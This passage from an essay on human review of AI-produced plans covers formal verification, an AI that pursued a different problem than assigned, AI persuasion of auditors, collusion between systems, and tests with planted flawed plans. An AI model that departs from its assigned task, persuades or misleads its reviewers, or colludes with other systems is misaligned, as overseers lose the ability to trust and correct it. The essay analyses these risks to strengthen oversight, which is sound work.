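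They also built a version that can answer queries about single entries without knowing the queries in advance, and used it to refute special cases of three further conjectures. They found that the method works only when one side of the tables is very short compared with the other, and they identified problems it doesn't speed up, such as deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line. The Lean check confirms the theorems but doesn't provide these further results. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month, so others could soon build on the work too.

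The Lean check is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the old assumptions are false, but it doesn't test whether the work was what people wanted. Anthropic's model was asked to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed this algorithm instead. Researchers were glad to have the result, but a hospital might not welcome a planner that solved a different problem from the one it was given.

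Most plans have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because such a checker needs an exact definition of success and a complete set of rules for what follows from what. No set of rules determines whether nurses will accept weekend shifts or whether a supplier will deliver on time. The hospital could build a mathematical model of itself and prove that the plan works in the model, but the plan could still fail in practice if the model is inaccurate.

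Parts of a plan can still be checked this way, including its arithmetic, its software and whether its rota breaks working-time rules. This is worth doing because it leaves the reviewer more time for the parts that need judgment. But a plan with many verified steps can look safer than it is, because the likely failure is in an assumption that nobody could verify.

### When the planner is also the teacher

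Reviewers who don't understand a plan may ask the AI that produced it to teach them. The AI will often be the best teacher available, but they may learn its mistakes along with its knowledge. Professionals who studied with KataGo, for example, did not discover its blind spot by doing so. A reviewer taught this way could pass every test the AI sets and still approve the plans it is wrong about.

The planner may also persuade reviewers instead of teaching them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In one experiment, the AI and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policy issues. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by an average of 8.3 percentage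 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

In these conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had lied (0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A reviewer's sense of having understood an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is true.

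These people were survey volunteers who talked with the AI for about 14 minutes, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade them. A professional reviewer has more time and can look things up. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people questioned again five to ten months later, but a reviewer may have to decide the same afternoon. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit them.

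The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words a message and made about 37 factual claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. A reviewer could similarly limit the planner to a short written case and check each claim before asking for more. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because even under the researchers' limits the AI was as persuasive as a well-prepared champion.

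In the coaching, 43 debaters spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made about 50 percent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance. They had copied the AI's habit of using many facts but couldn't produce facts as quickly as it did.

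### Independent teachers and tests against results

A reviewer could learn from a different AI, or from people, and use the planner only to answer questions. Drexler argues that deliberately making AI systems different makes it harder for them to collude. Different systems are also less likely to make the same mistakes. How much this helps depends on how different the systems are.

An organisation could add a second reviewer with the same error rates as the one who understands the plans, and carry out a plan only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, they will together reject 42 of the 50 bad plans instead of 30, and about 74 good ones instead of 38. The second reviewer is worth adding if carrying out a bad plan does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a good one. But if both reviewers learned from the same AI and miss the same 20 bad plans, the second catches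 no additional bad plans.

Independence is hard to achieve because developers train many AI models on similar material. In Go, Pelrine's attack worked on several engines that different people had built. Human teachers are a useful addition, even when they know less than the AI, because they are less likely to share its mistakes. But humans can also share mistakes with each other, and a room full of chess masters might all have rejected a good computer move.

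Testing a reviewer against results avoids relying on any teacher. Games are unusually good for this because the rules are fixed, the aim is agreed, and a player who doubts an engine's evaluation can play out the same position a hundred times. A hospital can try its weekend plan only once under the same conditions, so a plan that succeeds may have been lucky. Nobody finds out whether a rejected plan would have worked, so a reviewer who rejects too many good plans may never learn of the mistake.

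These differences also weaken the case for deference. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports the writer Gwern's prediction that in any partnership with a machine, people will soon be "only a liability". One reader replied that games with limited options and full information are a poor guide to everything else people do. Gwern answered that, in that case, people who celebrated teams of humans and engines should not have generalised from chess either. Both points seem right. Drexler thinks a single AI agent may be fine for playing board games, but recommends his model for projects such as building a factory, which take many skills over a long time. The best evidence for deference therefore comes from the kind of task where review matters least. Even within chess, Ciancarini and Pareschi found 63 studies of how players or programs choose a move and only 17 of longer-term planning.

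Reviewers of real plans can still get some feedback by dividing a plan into stages and writing down, before each one, what they expect to happen and what would make them stop. If the hospital opens one theatre for a month, a reviewer who predicted cancellations on Mondays will soon find out whether they happen. This works poorly for plans whose harm appears only at the end or can't be undone.

An organisation can also slip plans with known flaws in among the real ones, and it doesn't need many. With ten such plans, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of bad plans would reject at least four about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent of the time for a reviewer who catches 10 percent. The organisation should also include some sound but unfamiliar plans, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting anything strange.

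This test can miss flaws because people can plant only the ones they know about. Nobody would have thought to test Go players on doomed rings before a program discovered them. Another AI could search for bad plans that reviewers tend to approve, much as the attacker searched for positions that KataGo misjudged. It would provide valuable test cases, but it would also be trained to deceive reviewers, so the organisation would have to keep it strictly separate from the planner.
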